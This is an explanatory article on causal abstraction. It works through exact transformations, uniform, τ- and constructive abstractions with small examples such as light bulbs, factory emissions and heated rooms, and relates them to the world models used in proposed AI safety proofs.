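# Causal abstraction: when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a finer one, and what that means for safety proofs

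## Two causal models of one system

Causal abstraction is the branch of causal modelling that studies a single system described at two levels of detail. Its central question is when a model with few variables predicts the same effects of interventions as a model with many. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, but a physicist who wants to know what heating does to it reasons about temperature and pressure rather than individual molecules. Statistical physics explains why this works. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) points out that in other fields, people often build coarse descriptions from aggregate measurements with little theory to justify them. The paper proposes a general definition of when two causal models at different levels of detail are consistent. Recent work, such as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025)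 and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), still starts from that definition. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) reports that researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, human brains and deep learning models.

The more detailed of the two models is the low-level model, and the coarser one is the high-level model. These labels are relative, since a low-level model may well simplify something more detailed. Every causal model leaves things out and assumes that they stay at values that keep its equations correct. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) includes a model of a gas grill that has no variable for oxygen. The model works as long as there is enough oxygen for a flame.

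### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, an equation giving each variable from its direct causes and some noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The noise stands for everything outside the model that affects a variable. Rubenstein and colleagues use the name "structural equation model" for essentially the same object, and they illustrate it with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. B1 is 1 if the first bulb is shining and 0 if it is not, B2 does the same for the second bulb, and L is 1 if there is light in the room. The equations are

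- B1 = E1
- B2 = E2
- L = OR(B1, B2, E3)

where E1, E2 and E3 are independent tosses of a fair coin. OR is 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, so E3 plays the part of daylight through the window. The three coins can fall in eight equally likely ways and the room is dark in only one of them, which makes the probability of light 7/8.

A table of probabilities for the three variables would also give 7/8, but only the equations show what happens when somebody interferes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation of X by the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(B1 = 0), the first equation becomes B1 = 0, while B2 still follows its coin and L still follows the OR rule. The room is dark when E2 and E3 are both 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of light is 3/4. Under do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0), only the window can light the room, and the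 probability is 1/2.

Intervening on a variable can change only that variable and its effects, whereas observing it also gives evidence about its causes. If someone carries a lamp into the room, which amounts to do(L = 1), the probability that the first bulb is shining stays at 1/2. Suppose instead that someone opens the door and finds the room lit. The first bulb shines in half of all cases, and the room is lit in all of those, so the probability that the bulb is shining, given light, is 1/2 divided by 7/8, or 4/7.

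### Allowed interventions

Any equation in a causal model can be replaced with any constant, but whether the replacement means anything depends on what people can do to the real system. Rubenstein and colleagues note that do(B1 = 0) could stand for flipping a switch or taking out the bulb. In their version of the room, nobody can reach the switch and the window has no curtains, so people can only remove bulbs. The possible interventions are to do nothing (the "null intervention"), remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. They don't include do(B1 = 1), because nobody can force a bulb to shine, or do(L = 0), because nobody can cover the window.

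These four are the model's allowed interventions. In general, allowed interventions are the ones for which two models have to agree. Rubenstein and colleagues include the list in the definition of the model, alongside the equations and the noise. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, do the same and describe the list as the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other", for instance because we can control the variables. The choice of interventions matters a good deal, as the light bulbs will show.

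### One distribution for each intervention

Once its parameters are fixed, an ordinary statistical model gives one joint distribution over its variables. An SCM gives a whole family of them, one for each allowed intervention. For the room the family looks like this:

| B1, B2, L | Untouched | do(B1 = 0) | do(B2 = 0) | do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
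| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of light | 7/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A second model can match the "untouched" column and still be a bad model of the room. For example, a model could reverse the causal order by first drawing whether there is light, with probability 7/8, and then drawing the states of the bulbs from the correct conditional probabilities. It would reproduce the "untouched" column, and no amount of passive observation could distinguish it from the original. But because the bulbs are now effects of the light, removing both of them in this model leaves the probability of light at 7/8, when it should be 1/2. Any comparison between causal models therefore has to check each intervention separately.

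### Counting the bulbs

Now suppose that a caretaker wants a simpler model, one that records how many bulbs are shining and ignores which. Let N = B1 + B2, and keep L as it is. The function that turns each detailed state into a coarse one is the state map, written τ. Here

τ(b1, b2, l) = (b1 + b2, l).

The map sends the states (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) to the same coarse state, in which one bulb is shining and the room is lit, so nobody can tell from the coarse state which of the two it came from.

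A state map also carries probabilities upwards. The probability of a coarse state is the total probability of all the detailed states that τ sends to it, and the resulting distribution is the pushforward of the detailed one. In symbols, if P is a distribution over detailed states, its pushforward τ(P) gives a coarse state y the probability

τ(P)(y) = P({x : τ(x) = y}).

In the untouched room, "one bulb shining, lit" collects 1/4 from each of the two states just mentioned and ends up with 1/2. Doing this to every column of the first table gives a smaller one, in which the two single removals have become identical:

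| N, L | Untouched | One bulb removed (either) | Both bulbs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The rows now list values of N, but the columns are still labeled by interventions on the bulbs. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that a pushforward is a distribution over coarse states labeled by a detailed intervention. To reason with N alone, the caretaker needs a coarse model that has its own equations and interventions and produces these columns without referring to B1 or B2.

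In the obvious coarse model, N is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and L is 1 if N is at least 1 and equals the daylight coin E3 otherwise. Without intervention, this model gives exactly the first column. Under do(N = 0), the constant 0 replaces the equation for N, so light depends only on the window and the model gives exactly the last column. So do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0) in the detailed model corresponds to do(N = 0) in the coarse one, and the caretaker can predict the result of that action just as well without tracking the individual bulbs.

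The correspondence fails in the middle column, because no intervention in the caretaker's model matches do(B1 = 0). After somebody removes one bulb, N is still random, taking the values 0 and 1 with equal probability, but do(N = 0), do(N = 1) and do(N = 2) all make N constant. Intervening on L would make the light constant, and the light is still random too. The only remaining option is the null intervention, under which both bulbs shine a quarter of the time, and that cannot happen with one bulb gone.

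Better equations would not fix this. Every do-intervention except the null one holds at least one variable constant. Rubenstein and colleagues observe that if a pushforward leaves every coarse variable random, it cannot come from a non-null intervention in any SCM over those variables. In the caretaker's case, N and L are random both when the room is untouched and when one bulb is removed. Both cases would have to correspond to the null intervention, which gives only one distribution in any SCM, but their distributions differ.

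A test by Beckers and Halpern gives the same answer without using probabilities. It applies the state map to every combination of values compatible with the detailed intervention, whether or not the equations would ever produce that combination. With B1 set to 0, the result is every coarse state in which N is 0 or 1. A coarse intervention must fix some variables at a single value each and leave the others entirely free. Restricting N to 0 or 1 does neither, so no coarse intervention corresponds to setting B1 to 0. With both bulbs set to 0, the result is every coarse state in which N is 0, which corresponds to do(N = 0).

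Beckers and Halpern meet the same obstacle in a model of an election with 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing at both levels, but making voter 3 vote in favour has no clear counterpart among the group totals, so they allow interventions only on the advertisements.

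Only part of the caretaker's model fails. The rule for the light is correct in every column: the room is lit half the time when no bulb is shining, and always lit when at least one is. Anyone who knew that N had become a fair toss between 0 and 1 could use the rule to get the right answer, 3/4. Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which replace a variable's equation with a constant, from soft ones, which replace it with a different function. Removing one bulb acts on N like a soft intervention.

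Allowing soft interventions would therefore make the coarse model work here, but someone would have to specify N's new behaviour using information from the detailed model. Suppose the second bulb shone 90% of the time and the first still 50%. N would then be 1 with probability 0.9 if the first bulb were removed and 0.5 if the second were. The caretaker would have to know which bulb was gone to choose the right probability, and N was supposed to make that unnecessary.

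The easier remedy is to shorten the list of allowed interventions. If the caretaker only ever removes both bulbs or neither, the coarse model is correct in every allowed case. If removing a single bulb is allowed again, the model fails. The caretaker would have to treat that removal either as do(N = 0), which gives a probability of light of 1/2, or as no intervention, which gives 7/8. The correct probability is 3/4. The equations and the state map are the same in both cases, so whether N is a good variable depends on which interventions on the bulbs are allowed.

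There are two ways to predict how an intervention affects the coarse variables. One can intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result, or translate the intervention first and work entirely in the coarse model N. Rubenstein and colleagues call N an exact transformation of the detailed model when, roughly, both methods give the same distribution for every allowed intervention. One can then reason about those interventions with N alone. Few coarse models of anything complicated will meet this condition, so it also matters how much the two predictions can differ, how one would find out, and which conclusions still hold despite the difference.

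### Why safety proofs raise the question

The last of these matters to anyone who wants to prove that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and what state comes next. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, in the best case by producing a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.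 The verifier works on the policy and the world model, so the proof is about the model. Under the proposal, the world model need only be detailed enough for the specification and the setting in which the AI operates. Such a model relates to the physical and social world roughly as N relates to the two bulbs, and a theorem about the model holds for the world only as far as that relation allows.

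## Exact transformations: the basic consistency condition

To state in general when a coarse model like the caretaker's is correct, we need a second map alongside the state map τ. The intervention map ω sends each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse one. For a caretaker who removes both bulbs or neither, ω sends the null intervention to the null intervention and do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0) to do(N = 0).

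### The definition

Write P(i) for the distribution that the low-level model gives under an intervention i, and Q(k) for the distribution that the high-level model gives under an intervention k. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one, for a given state map τ, if there is a surjective and order-preserving intervention map ω such that

τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

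The left side is the result of intervening on the low-level model and then coarsening, while the right side is the result of translating the intervention first and applying it to the high-level model. The two sides must be equal as joint distributions over all the high-level variables, so matching averages is not enough. "Surjective" means that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. The diagram below shows what "order-preserving" means.

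The condition is hard to satisfy mainly because the same map has to work for every intervention in the family, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out. Matching a single pair of distributions is easy, because some map, random if necessary, turns any distribution into any other.

Rubenstein and colleagues allow models with cyclic equations and noise terms that depend on each other, as long as the equations have a unique solution (with probability one) under every allowed intervention. Their definition compares only the distributions the two models produce, not their equations or noise, which is one reason Beckers and Halpern consider it too weak.

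### The commuting diagram

Interventions have a natural order. We write i ≤ j if j fixes every variable that i fixes, at the same value, and possibly others. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, but removing the first and removing the second are not comparable. The null intervention ∅ comes before everything. The map ω preserves this order if ω(i) ≤ ω(j) whenever i ≤ j.

For any two allowed interventions with i ≤ j, Rubenstein and colleagues draw a diagram like this one:

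```
            do(i)                do(j)
  P(∅)  ----------->  P(i)  ------------->  P(j)
   |                   |                     |
   | τ                 | τ                   | τ
   v                   v                     v
  Q(∅)  ----------->  Q(ω(i))  ---------->  Q(ω(j))
           do(ω(i))             do(ω(j))
```

The top row follows the detailed model from the untouched system to intervention i and then to intervention j. The bottom row follows the corresponding steps in the coarse model, and the vertical arrows map the detailed model's distributions to the coarse model's. The diagram commutes if all routes between any two corners end at the same distribution.

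A gas provides an example of the left-hand square. A physicist who wants to know how heating affects temperature and pressure could choose a change to the molecules' motions that amounts to this heating, work out what every molecule does, and then compute the final temperature and pressure. This route goes right and then down. The physicist could instead go down first and then right, reasoning only about temperature and pressure. In an exact transformation, both routes give the same answer, whichever suitable molecular change the physicist chose.

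The right-hand square describes extending an existing intervention i to j. The bottom arrow from Q(ω(i)) to Q(ω(j)) exists only if ω(j) adds to ω(i) without undoing any of it, which order preservation guarantees.

Rubenstein and colleagues argue that people can treat the coarse variables as causes in their own right only when the diagram commutes, and that only then is a sentence such as "raising temperature increases pressure" meaningful. Taken literally, this would make most everyday causal talk meaningless, since few of the variables in it belong to an exact model of anything. They are less strict in their closing discussion, where they suggest relaxing the equality to an approximate one because people may prefer a small, slightly inaccurate model to a complicated accurate one.

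### What the two conditions on ω add

Without surjectivity, a coarse model could include actions that nobody can perform. The caretaker could add do(N = 2) to the list, and the model would predict a lit room with certainty, even though nobody in the story can force a bulb to shine. Surjectivity requires that at least one allowed action on the bulbs carries out each coarse intervention. So if people can physically perform the detailed model's interventions, they can also perform the coarse model's.

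The case for order preservation is less obvious, and Rubenstein and colleagues make it with two small examples. Both have the equations

- X1 = E1
- X2 = E2
- X3 = X1 + X2 + E3

and both allow the null intervention, do(X2 = 0), and do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0). One can picture two people pushing a cart. X1 and X2 are their pushes, with a push to the right counting as positive, and X3 is how far the cart moves. The coarse model keeps only the total push, Y1 = X1 + X2, and the movement, Y2 = X3.

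Suppose first that the pushes always cancel, so that E2 = −E1. If nobody interferes, the total push is 0. Stopping the second person makes the total vary as E1 does, and stopping both brings it back to 0. Now take a coarse model in which Y1 varies like E1 when left alone and the only intervention is do(Y1 = 0). All the distributions match under this translation:

| Detailed model | Total push | Coarse model |
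|---|---|---|
| ∅ | always 0 | do(Y1 = 0) |
| do(X2 = 0) | varies like E1 | ∅ |
| do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | always 0 | do(Y1 = 0) |

But the translation is absurd, because it treats a cart that nobody has interfered with as one on which somebody has intervened, and a cart with one person stopped as untouched. Order preservation rules this out. Suppose both lists include the null intervention ∅ and ω is surjective, so that some intervention i translates to ∅. Since ∅ ≤ i, order preservation requires ω(∅) ≤ ∅. Only ∅ satisfies this, so ω must send "do nothing" to "do nothing".

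Matching distributions under every allowed intervention is not enough. Suppose the first person always pushes with force 1 while the second person's push varies. The coarse model now has Y1 = 1 plus a random term and allows do(Y1 = 0) and do(Y1 = 1). The null intervention translates to itself, stopping the second person translates to do(Y1 = 1), and stopping both translates to do(Y1 = 0). Again every distribution matches. In the detailed model, somebody who has stopped the second person can then stop the first as well. In the coarse model, the same plan first fixes the total push at 1 and then fixes it at 0, which contradicts the first step.

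In both examples, the coarse model gives the right outcome if you use ω to translate one action at a time. Errors arise when you use the model to plan a sequence of actions, or to tell an untouched system from one that someone has changed.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* keeps the order condition, but some other papers don't. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) restates the 2017 definition with surjectivity but without the order condition, and by that version both carts are exact. The paper's own framework avoids the problem because a map between variables determines which interventions correspond, so no one can choose an odd ω. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats exact transformations as a special case of a broader theory whose general definition has no order condition. For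 a stronger relation, called strong causal abstraction, it separately requires that the null intervention translate to itself.

### Leaving variables out

Exactness is a demanding condition, but Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications meet it: leaving variables out, averaging them, and replacing a process by its equilibrium. They warn that each result depends on which interventions are allowed, and that the transformations would not be exact if more were allowed. This dependence is the most important thing to know about the theorems, although the proofs show that the warning is a little too broad.

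Some transformations stay exact whatever do-interventions are added to the list. One example is leaving out a childless variable, meaning one that appears in no other variable's equation. In the room with two bulbs, the light L is childless. Leaving it out gives a model with only the two bulbs, and ω deletes every mention of L. Carrying in a lamp, do(L = 1), becomes the null intervention, and do(B1 = 0, L = 1) becomes do(B1 = 0). Since nothing depends on L, forcing it to any value doesn't affect the bulbs. The proof works for any set of do-interventions.

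Variables that do have children are a different matter. A modeller can leave one out if the model has no cycles and no allowed intervention ever touches that variable. The method is substitution. Suppose that people can remove only the second bulb. Putting E1 in place of B1 in the equation for the light gives

L = OR(B2, E1, E3),

so the first bulb has joined the daylight as part of the background. Some background light is present three quarters of the time. The smaller model gives a probability of light of 7/8 when nobody intervenes and 3/4 when somebody removes the second bulb, exactly as before, and each intervention translates to itself.

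The transformation was exact only because no allowed intervention changed the first bulb, which it leaves out. If people can also remove that bulb, doing so lowers the true probability of light to 3/4. Because B2 and L both remain random after the removal, it can correspond only to the null intervention, under which the probability is 7/8. The same problem arose with the bulb count N. No other model over B2 and L would do better.

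Leaving out a variable can make the remaining noise terms dependent, even when nobody intervenes on that variable. Imagine two lamps on one circuit, each lit whenever the circuit has power. If the model leaves out the power supply, the lamps still go on and off together, so their noise terms must be dependent. Many textbook definitions require independent noise, and Rubenstein and colleagues note that the theorem would fail under that requirement. If the model has cycles, leaving out variables that nobody intervenes on requires further technical conditions.

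Composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so a modeller can remove variables one at a time. Repeating the two operations lets the modeller ignore downstream effects, skip the intermediate steps of a mechanism and treat upstream causes as noise. This is why people can sensibly model one part of a much larger system. It is also why a safety proof may not hold if an AI system can act on something that the world model left out as background.

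### Averaging

Averages are harder to justify, because they merge variables that may behave differently. Rubenstein and colleagues treat a linear case. There are n causes W1 to Wn and m effects Z1 to Zm, with the equations

- Wj = Ej
- Zi = Ai1 W1 + … + Ain Wn + Fi

and noise terms that can have any joint distribution. Think of the causes as the emissions of n factories and the effects as the pollution in m towns. The number Aij is then the pollution that one unit of emissions from factory j adds in town i, and the sum of column j in the matrix A is what that unit adds in all the towns together.

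The coarse model keeps only the mean of the emissions and the mean of the pollution. By the theorem, it is an exact transformation if all the columns have the same sum, a. This condition means that a unit of emissions adds the same total pollution whichever factory releases it, though the pollution can fall on different towns. The allowed interventions are to do nothing, or to set all the emissions, all the pollution levels, or both.

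The derivation takes three lines:

- mean of Z = (1/m) × (sum of column 1 × W1 + … + sum of column n × Wn) + mean of F
- = (a/m) × (W1 + … + Wn) + mean of F
- = (an/m) × mean of W + mean of F

Two matrices show the difference the column sums make. Both cases have two factories and two towns, and the noise F is zero.

| Rows of A | Column sums | W | Z | Mean of W | Mean of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
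| (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5) | 2 and 2 | (2, 4) | (4, 8) | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5) | 2 and 2 | (4, 2) | (5, 7) | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | (2, 4) | (2, 6) | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 6) | 3 | 5 |

With equal column sums, swapping the emissions of the two factories changes the pollution in each town but not the mean pollution. The coefficient an/m is 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, so mean emissions of 3 give mean pollution of 6. Beckers and Halpern print this coefficient. Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, which would give 3 because a/m is the right factor for total emissions, not mean emissions.

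With unequal column sums, the coarse intervention "set mean emissions to 3" would have to produce a mean pollution of both 4 and 5. No equation for the coarse model can do that, because the mean of W doesn't determine which of the two values results.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a general version of this requirement, the abstract invariance condition, for coarse models that sort the detailed variables into separate groups. Whenever τ maps two detailed states to the same coarse state, the detailed equations must yield the same coarse values from both, whatever the noise. The paper proves that a coarse model that answers all interventional and counterfactual questions correctly exists exactly when the detailed model, or another model that gives the same answers, satisfies this condition. For plain averages in a linear model, the condition reduces to equal column sums.

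The choice of average can cause this kind of failure. In the second matrix, a unit of emissions from the first factory adds twice as much pollution as a unit from the second. Counting the first factory's emissions double gives a weighted total of 2W1 + W2, which is 8 for the emissions (2, 4) and 10 for (4, 2). Halving these totals gives the correct mean pollution, 4 and 5.

Weights on the effects can help too, as an example from Buchholz and colleagues shows. It has the equations Y1 = 3X1 + X2 + U1 and Y2 = X2 + U2, so the column sums are 3 and 2 and plain averaging fails. But if Y2 counts double, then

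Y1 + 2Y2 = 3(X1 + X2) + U1 + 2U2,

and the sum X1 + X2 is all that one needs to know about the causes. Buchholz and colleagues remark that it is crucial here for every distribution to be Gaussian. The algebra suggests otherwise, since the same line holds for noise of any shape, and Rubenstein and colleagues place no restriction on the noise in their theorem.

None of this holds when a regulator intervenes on only one factory. Suppose the regulator fixes W1 at 2 and lets W2 vary. Even with equal column sums, this intervention has no coarse counterpart, just like removing one bulb, because both means still vary.

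### Replacing a process by its equilibrium

Coarse models can also leave out time. A chemist may care only about the final proportions in a reaction, and an economist about where prices settle. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a process in discrete steps, in which the state at each step is a linear function of the state before it plus noise:

X(t + 1) = A X(t) + E.

The state map sends the whole history of the process to its limit. Two assumptions ensure that this limit exists. The matrix A must be a contraction, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed number below 1. The noise E must be drawn at random once and then stay the same at every step. Rubenstein and colleagues interpret the second assumption as describing a process that settles quickly compared with changes in its surroundings. The allowed interventions hold some variables at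 fixed values for all time.

Two adjoining rooms make a simple example. Measure each temperature in degrees above the air outside. Every hour each room keeps half of its own warmth and gains a quarter of its neighbour's, and a heater adds 1.5 degrees to the first room:

- X1(t + 1) = 0.5 X1(t) + 0.25 X2(t) + 1.5
- X2(t + 1) = 0.25 X1(t) + 0.5 X2(t)

At equilibrium nothing changes from one hour to the next. Writing Y1 and Y2 for the final temperatures and solving each equation for its own variable gives the coarse model:

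- Y1 = 0.5 Y2 + 3
- Y2 = 0.5 Y1

The solution is 4 degrees in the first room and 2 in the second. If we hold the first room at 10 degrees permanently, the second settles at 5, since 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 5. The coarse model gives the same answer in one step, because do(Y1 = 10) turns the second equation into Y2 = 5. The theorem extends this agreement to any contracting linear process and any choice of variables to hold fixed. The proof shows that the process remains a contraction when we fix some of its variables, so it still has a unique limit.

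In the coarse model, each room's temperature depends on the other's. Circular equations like these are hard to read as a sequence of events, since neither variable comes first. The detailed model has no such circle, because each temperature depends only on values from the hour before. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a cyclic causal model can be interpreted as the result of removing time from a process that has no cycles.

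Their warning about larger sets of interventions is partly right here. If somebody opens a window in the first room for an hour, the temperatures eventually return to 4 and 2 degrees, so the action translates to the null intervention and the model stays exact. But if somebody sets the first room to 10 degrees and to 0 in alternate hours, the second room then swings between about 3.3 and 1.7 degrees forever. The temperatures have no limit, so τ gives no value for the coarse model to match. Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, handle interventions that vary in time by letting the coarse model's variables describe lasting patterns of change as well as fixed values.

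The contraction assumption matters just as much. Suppose that the rooms have no heater and lose no heat to the outside, and that each hour both take on the average of their two temperatures. The equilibrium equations then reduce to Y1 = Y2, which any shared temperature satisfies. If both rooms are at 0 degrees and somebody briefly heats the first to 10, both end up at 5 and stay there. The final state therefore depends on the rooms' history, which the equilibrium equations leave out.

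Similar limits apply to other dynamical systems. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) derives equilibrium equations for continuously changing systems by setting every rate of change to zero. It represents an intervention on a variable by replacing that variable's equation with one that holds it at the chosen value. The resulting equations have a unique solution if the system is stable under that particular intervention, so stability without the intervention isn't enough. If the noise keeps changing, the process may settle into a steady distribution instead of a single state. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) models these distributions. According to that paper, using the equilibrium equations causally requires specifying the intervention carefully and checking that the model's assumptions still hold under it.

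*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows that structural causal models can fail to capture how a system's equilibrium behaviour responds to interventions, and proposes a broader class, causal constraints models. It proves that such a model always exists if the system has a unique solution of a suitable form under every intervention. However, the model built in the proof is not compact, and compactness is usually the reason for wanting a coarse model.

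## Stricter definitions and the problem of trivial abstractions

Surjectivity and order preservation rule out some absurd translations between models, but Beckers and Halpern think they still allow too many. They point out that an abstraction should ignore only inessential differences, and that exact transformations can relate models whose differences are plainly essential. They propose four relations, each of which excludes unwanted cases that the previous definition allowed.

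### Matches that depend on the noise

Beckers and Halpern begin with two unrelated models. Suppose one describes a thermostat and the other an election. The noise in each takes a single value with probability 1, so the room always ends up at 20 degrees and a proposition always wins by 60 votes to 39. Both models allow only the null intervention. Now let the state map send every state of the thermostat model to "wins by 60 to 39". The pushforward and the election model's own distribution both put all their probability on that result, so the election model is an exact transformation of the thermostat model. The same construction works in the other direction.

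The match is possible because exactness doesn't constrain the coarse model in situations that never arise under the given noise and the allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation. The maps τ and ω stay fixed, and for every distribution over the low-level noise there must be some distribution over the high-level noise that makes the transformation exact. If the allowed interventions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities. Write low(u, i) for the state that the detailed model reaches with noise u under intervention i, and high(u, k) for the same thing in the coarse model. There must be a function σ from low-level noise to high-level noise such that

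τ(low(u, i)) = high(σ(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

The two factories from the averaging theorem show what this adds. With the matrix whose column sums are unequal, suppose that the noise always makes the factories emit equal amounts, and that the only possible intervention sets both to the same value. Mean pollution is then 1.5 times mean emissions, so emissions of 3 and 3 give a mean pollution of 4.5. A coarse model with that coefficient is exact, but only because the noise keeps the emissions equal. If the noise produces 2 and 4 instead, mean emissions are 3 and mean pollution is 4. Setting both factories to 3 then leaves mean emissions at 3 but raises mean pollution to 4.5. In an SCM, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so no coarse model can reproduce this, and the transformation isn't uniform.

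Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, each of the two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, although they write that neither is. The state map sends every thermostat state to the same election result, so the pushforward is the same for any noise in the thermostat, and the election model can keep its original noise. Their next definition excludes the pair by requiring the state map to reach every coarse state.

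### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Uniform transformations still leave the choice of ω open, and Beckers and Halpern show how this freedom can be misused. In one model, X1 follows its own noise, X2 copies X1, and the only allowed interventions set X1. In another, X1 and X2 each follow their own noise, and the only allowed interventions set both variables to the same value. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate do(X1 = 1) into do(X1 = 1, X2 = 1), and likewise for 0. In both models, both variables then take the value set by the intervention. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one has a causal link from X1 to X2. Since τ leaves every state unchanged, one would expect ω to leave every intervention unchanged too.

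A second example adds detail where an abstraction should remove it. We can give any model an extra on-off variable that affects all the others. The original equations hold while the new variable is on, and the other variables can behave in any way while it is off. The state map sends each original state to the same state with the new variable on. The larger model then counts as a uniform transformation of the original, even though half of what it describes has no counterpart in the original.

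Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to require a surjective τ and to compute ω from it, using the test that ruled out removing a single bulb in the caretaker's model. Write C(i) for the states compatible with an intervention i, meaning those in which the variables that i sets have the values it gives them. The induced intervention map is then

ω_τ(i) = k exactly when τ(C(i)) = C(k).

At most one k can satisfy the equation, and if none does, i has no translation. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one if three conditions hold. First, τ is surjective. Second, the condition for a uniform transformation holds with ω_τ as the intervention map and a surjective σ. Third, the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

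This excludes all three examples. With the identity as state map, do(X1 = 1) can only translate to do(X1 = 1), which isn't an allowed intervention in the second model. The example with the extra variable fails because τ never reaches a state in which that variable is off, and the constant map from thermostat to election fails because it reaches only one election result.

Order preservation now follows automatically, because an intervention that fixes more variables is compatible with fewer states. The low-level null intervention also always translates to the high-level one. Both cart examples that Rubenstein and colleagues used to justify the order condition are therefore ruled out without a special rule. In the second example, stopping one person leaves the total push free to take any value, so ω_τ translates that intervention to the null intervention and no longer allows do(Y1 = 1).

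### Energy, pixels and a shared lamp

A modeller can still obtain a τ-abstraction by allowing only a few interventions. Strong abstraction removes that choice by requiring that every intervention on the coarse model be the translation of some low-level intervention, and that the two models agree under every low-level intervention that has a translation.

Beckers and Halpern show how demanding this is with an object in the earth's gravitational field. The detailed model has a velocity V, a height H and a mass M, which don't affect one another. The coarse model keeps only the kinetic energy K and the potential energy P:

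τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh).

Suppose that the noise sets all three detailed variables to 1.

| Low-level intervention | Translation | v, h, m | K | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 9.81 |
| do(M = 2) | None | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 19.62 |
| do(V = 4, M = 1) | do(K = 8) | 4, 1, 1 | 8 | 9.81 |
| do(V = 2, M = 4) | do(K = 8) | 2, 1, 4 | 8 | 39.24 |

With the mass fixed at 2, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any combination of energies, so ω_τ translates do(M = 2) to the null intervention. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, and without an intervention, the coarse model can't produce two different pairs of energies for the same noise. The last two rows show a related failure, in which both interventions raise the kinetic energy to 8, but one leaves the potential energy unchanged and the other quadruples it.

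Beckers and Halpern say the example violates both requirements of strong abstraction, but under the definition it violates only one, the requirement that the two models agree. Every coarse intervention does have a low-level counterpart, because setting V and M fixes K and leaves P free, while setting H and M fixes P and leaves K free. If the only allowed interventions are leaving the object alone and setting all three variables at once, the energies do form a τ-abstraction.

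The pixel example fails the other requirement. Suppose each pixel in a 100 by 100 grid is black or white, and the coarse model records the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each count can be anything from 0 to 5,000, but the halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. If the whole upper half is black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black pixels. An intervention that set the upper count to 5,000 and left the other count entirely free would have to allow a left count of 0, which is impossible. People can set the two counts together but never one alone. Beckers and Halpern note that a single count of the black pixels in the two halves taken together would be a strong abstraction.

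Their last example amounts to two rooms, each lit by its own lamp and by a shared lamp in the hall. The coarse model records only whether each room is lit. If each lamp is on independently with probability 1/2, both rooms are dark with probability 1/8. Removing the hall lamp raises that probability to 1/4. All four combinations of lit and dark rooms are still possible without the hall lamp, so removing it translates to no intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model would therefore have to assign both 1/8 and 1/4 to the two rooms being dark with no intervention.

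In all these cases, the problem is that one detailed variable contributes to two coarse ones. The mass affects both energies, the upper left quarter is included in both counts, and the hall lamp lights both rooms.

### One group of variables for each coarse variable

Constructive abstraction rules out this kind of sharing. Beckers and Halpern define it as a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and each high-level variable is a function of its own group. Any low-level variables left over form one more group, the unmapped variables. The caretaker's model qualifies, with the two bulbs in one group and the light in another. The energies don't qualify because the mass would have to belong to two groups.

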